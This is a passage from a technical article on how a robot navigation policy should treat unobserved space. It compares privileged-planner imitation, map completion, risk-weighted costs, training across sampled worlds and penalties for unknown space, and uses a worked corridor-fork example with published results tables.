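which is 21.5 metres at $q=0.5$. The planner averages 15 metres, and the best a robot can do without its knowledge is 16. The imitation gap is the performance a learner loses because its teacher acts on information the learner lacks. Here it is 6.5 metres, of which only 1 metre is unavoidable. As Arora and colleagues pointed out about such teachers, their demonstrations contain no looks to copy.

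In *NavOL*, Wei, Gu and Zhang (2026) train a robot with a planner of this kind. The robot drives through simulated homes using colour and depth images. At every step, the planner, which has the complete map, computes the best path from the robot's current position, and the policy learns to reproduce it. The robot follows its own policy at 80 per cent of steps and the planner at the rest.

Letting the robot make its own mistakes solves part of the problem. A planner that knows the passage is blocked never enters it, so recordings of its trips contain no examples of backing out. In NavOL, when the robot enters a blocked passage, it is trained on the planner's answer from that point, which is to turn round. The 21.5-metre figure assumes that the robot has learned this. The robot still doesn't learn to look, because the planner's answer at the start is always to go one way or the other.

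In eight test scenes, the trained policy reached the goal on 69.0 per cent of trips, compared with 42.2 per cent for NavDP, the system whose weights it started from. On a real four-legged robot, it succeeded in 25 of 30 trials, compared with 8 of 30 for NavDP. NavDP had also learned from computed paths through known scenes, so the comparison measures the benefit of practising in the simulator, not the loss from copying a teacher that sees everything.

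The published averages imply that, on successful trips, the shortest path was about 92 per cent as long as the distance driven, which leaves little room for long detours. Trips in which the robot took a wrong turn and got stuck would be among the 31 per cent that failed. A direct test would be to add doors that are sometimes closed to the same scenes, then compare this policy with an identical network trained on the distance it actually drove.

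Restricting the planner to the robot's partial map would remove the unfair advantage, but the planner would then need a default assumption about unobserved space. If it assumed that space was free, the robot would learn from a naive planner.

### Predicting the missing part

Complete maps are rare outdoors, where a robot may have only recordings of earlier drives. *TravSUITE* (Triest, Shaban and colleagues, 2026) uses such recordings to train a full-size all-terrain vehicle to fill in its map. For each moment of a drive, the software builds a fuller map from everything the vehicle's sensors recorded before and after that moment. A network learns to predict this fuller map from only the earlier observations. The later observations provide the training targets, so nobody has to label the data.

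The same network learns how much to avoid each piece of ground by comparing the path it would choose with the path a human driver took. The training and test data came from about four hours of driving. Also training the network to fill in the map reduced the average deviation from the driver's path by 21 per cent on the main test set and by 9 per cent on data from a second site.

Triest and colleagues then ran four versions on a snowy course of about 1.4 kilometres. A safety operator intervened if a collision seemed imminent or the vehicle stopped making progress.

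| Version | Interventions | Of which collisions | Average speed (m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filling-in | 4 | 1 | 4.33 |
| Filling-in with a hand-designed cost formula | 1 | 1 | 5.23 |
| Filling-in with learned costs | 2 | 2 | 4.79 |
| Learned costs with extra weight on bad outcomes | 1 | 0 | 4.49 |

One of the four interventions without filling-in closely resembles the mistake in the fork. The next waypoint was about 150 metres to the vehicle's left, beyond vegetation that the camera could not see. The network gave this vegetation a low cost, so the vehicle drove towards it and got stuck in a dead end. The other versions inferred from the surroundings that the unseen area probably had a high cost, and took a longer path along the trail.

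The version that didn't fill in its map also used a smaller network, but size probably doesn't explain the difference. In the tests on recorded drives, a large network without the filling-in task did even worse than the small one. The intervention counts are too low to rank the three versions that did fill in their maps.

Predictions can also be too favourable. The course included traffic cones, which had not appeared in training, and the version with learned costs planned a path straight through them. Learned planners failed in a similar way in the coloured mazes, where they followed a cue that no longer led to the goal.

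#### Giving bad outcomes more weight

The fourth version avoided the cones because its network predicts a range of possible costs for each cell. The planner can use the average of only the worst outcomes, a measure called conditional value at risk, instead of the average of all outcomes. The vehicle becomes more cautious when it is moving fast and less cautious when it is making little progress.

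In the fork, suppose the designer scores each behaviour by the average of its worst fifth of outcomes. At $q=0.9$, the passage is blocked in half of these outcomes, so entering scores 23 metres, the known route 20 and looking first 16, and the robot looks. At $q=0.5$, the passage is blocked in all of them, so the scores are the same as under full pessimism and the robot takes the known route. It looks only when $q$ is above 0.82. The designer's level of caution therefore determines both whether the robot looks and whether it enters.

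#### Training in many possible worlds

A single predicted cost for the passage gives the robot no reason to look, just as average road costs give the driver no reason to in Nikolova and Karger's example. The designer needs to sample complete maps, some with the passage open and some with it blocked, and train one policy on all of them without indicating which map it is in. Training then scores looking first by its true average distance of $21-10q$ metres.

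Ni, Derman and colleagues (2025) apply this approach to fixed data in *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism*. Their agent trains on a range of world models that fit the records and chooses its actions from the whole history of what it has observed, so it can adapt once it starts acting. The method does not penalize unfamiliar actions. In a bandit example, it worked well on poor-quality data where pessimism failed. On larger benchmarks, it was competitive with leading pessimistic methods and set new best results on 7 data sets.

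In the fork, the probabilities don't have to be very accurate. Any estimate of $q$ between 0.1 and $15/16$ leads the robot to look first, and looking first is never more than 1 metre worse than the best policy, whatever the real $q$ is. A bad estimate causes serious harm only if it is so close to 0 or 1 that the robot stops looking. Without recorded trips or other evidence, though, the designer's choice of possible worlds is itself a default assumption.

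### Marking what is unknown

A designer who can't predict the unobserved part of the map can still label it unknown rather than free. The map then needs three labels (free, occupied and unknown), and the designer must decide how the unknown label affects the learning signal.

#### Lowering the weight of untested ground

Mattamala, Frey and colleagues (2024) use weights in *Wild Visual Navigation*, a system that teaches a legged robot which ground it can walk on. A person drives the robot around for a few minutes. Ground it crosses gets a score $\tau$ between 0 and 1, depending on how closely its actual speed matched the commanded speed. Most of each camera image shows ground the robot never touched, and the system gives this ground a score of 0 but doesn't fully trust that score. If $T$ is the set of image segments the robot crossed and $\hat\tau_n$ is the network's prediction for segment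 $n$, training minimises

$$\sum_{n\in T}(\hat\tau_n-\tau_n)^2+\sum_{n\notin T}(1-c_n)\,\hat\tau_n^2.$$

The confidence $c_n$ measures how much a segment resembles ground the robot has crossed. If the robot has walked only part of a path, the rest of the path has a confidence near 1, so its pessimistic default score of 0 has almost no weight. A tree looks unlike anything the robot has walked on, so its confidence is near 0 and the default score has almost full weight.

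When a sample is left out of this sum, the network still evaluates the segment by its resemblance to others, so the default assumption becomes that similar-looking ground behaves similarly. Leaving a cell out of a route's cost would instead treat that ground as having zero cost.

After less than two minutes of training on a park footpath, the robot followed the path in three runs of 0.5 to 1.4 kilometres. For one run, Mattamala and colleagues used less conservative settings, and a person had to correct the robot when it headed for patches of mud that looked like the path. One change made confidence fall more slowly as ground looked less familiar. For a segment four standard deviations from typical walked ground, this change lowers the weight of the pessimistic score from 0.86 to 0.59. The other change let the system accept more doubtful ground as walkable, so the steering errors can't be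 attributed to the weights alone.

At the fork, this method would judge the passage by its appearance. If the passage looked like corridors the robot had already walked through, the robot would enter, and a locked door round the corner would not change the estimate. The weights help with ground that the camera can see but the robot hasn't tested, but they give the robot no reason to look at what is out of view.

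#### Charging for moves into unseen space

Malczyk and colleagues' drone pays a penalty for every small cube of space within 0.4 metres of it that is either occupied or unknown:

$$p_t=-\lambda_p\cdot\#\{\text{occupied or unknown cubes within 0.4 m}\}.$$

The constant $\lambda_p$ sets the size of the penalty. Flying right up to unseen space is penalized as much as flying right up to a wall. If the drone first turns its camera toward the space and sees that it is free, the space no longer adds to the penalty.

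A penalty for acting without looking gives looking a value even if the rest of the signal is optimistic. In the fork, with a penalty of 2 metres for entering the passage without having seen its state, the optimistic scores are 12 for the naive policy, 11 for looking first and 20 for the known route, so the robot looks first. Any penalty above 1 metre has this effect, and the designer doesn't need to know $q$. The robot travels at most 1 extra metre per trip, when looking turns out to be unnecessary.

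The penalty works because the robot can avoid it by looking. But in the walking-video simulator, a robot could not see more ground by turning its head, because the original walker's camera determined its view. This may be one reason penalising unobserved ground lowered the success rate there.

Malczyk and colleagues tested nine versions of their drone in simulated corridors. The table shows five of them in the hardest setting, with 30 obstacles.

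| Version | Reached the goal | Crashed | Share of space seen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed camera | 65.3% | 32.4% | 26.5% |
| Fixed camera, local map | 85.5% | 4.8% | 29.6% |
| Movable camera | 83.2% | 16.3% | 41.5% |
| Movable camera, local map | 95.4% | 2.6% | 43.4% |
| Movable camera, local map, reward for new space | 94.3% | 2.9% | 63.4% |

The local map, which labels each cube as free, occupied or unknown, reduced crashes substantially with either camera. The map also keeps a record of obstacles after they leave the camera's view, so the unknown label may account for only part of the reduction. All nine versions were trained with the penalty for unknown space, so the experiment doesn't show how much the penalty contributed.

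The last row adds a reward for every cube the drone sees for the first time. With it, the drone saw far more of the corridor but did not reach the goal more often. Seeing more helps only if it changes a decision, and in a straight corridor most of the extra views probably didn't change any.

A trial with a real drone was more like the fork. In a T-shaped corridor, the version with this extra reward turned its camera to scan the side branch before choosing a direction. This is the right behaviour, but training also rewarded the drone for seeing new space, so it may have looked for that reason rather than because the view helped it choose.

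### What each replacement requires

The replacements differ in what the designer has to know or collect. The table gives the average distance in the fork for a robot that follows each signal perfectly.

| Learning signal | Behaviour | $q=0.5$ | $q=0.9$ | What the designer needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unknown cells free | Enters the passage | 23 | 12.6 | Nothing |
| Unknown cells blocked | Takes the known route | 20 | 20 | Nothing |
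| Estimates from records, minus a penalty | Looks first | 16 | 12 | Enough recorded trips that looked first |
| Distance driven on complete maps | Looks first | 16 | 12 | Complete maps with realistic doors |
| Copying a planner with the complete map | Enters on a share $q$ of trips | 21.5 | 13.3 | Complete maps |
| Distance driven on sampled maps | Looks first | 16 | 12 | A rough estimate of $q$ |
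| Unknown cells free, with a charge for entering unseen space | Looks first | 16 | 12 | A record of what the robot has seen |

A designer with realistic complete maps has little reason to use any learning signal other than the distance driven on them. Without such maps, a penalty for entering unseen space requires the least information, but its size is harder to choose in a real building than in the fork example. If the penalty is too small, the robot doesn't look first. If it is very large, the robot treats places it cannot inspect as blocked, with the losses that this default brings.

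The free-space assumption remains sensible when a wrong guess wastes little. Let $W$ be the distance wasted by entering a blocked passage and returning, and $c$ the distance that a look adds. If entering is worth considering at all, going in without looking is better than looking first when

$$(1-q)\,W<c.$$

In the fork, $W$ is 16 metres and $c$ is 1 metre, so the threshold is $15/16$. If the robot could see the blockage after 2 metres instead of 8, $W$ would be 4 metres and the threshold would fall to $3/4$. The optimistic assumption is therefore better suited to open terrain, where a robot sees most obstacles early and can go round them. It is also a reasonable choice for a planner that must reach its goal if a route exists, or for a designer who has no evidence about the buildings the robot will enter, as long as the robot observes the results and replans.

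The same rule shows when the assumption is dangerous. If a wrong guess could damage a fast vehicle, and the designer considers the damage as bad as 1,000 extra metres of driving, skipping a look that adds 1 metre of driving makes sense only if the passage is open more than 99.9 per cent of the time.
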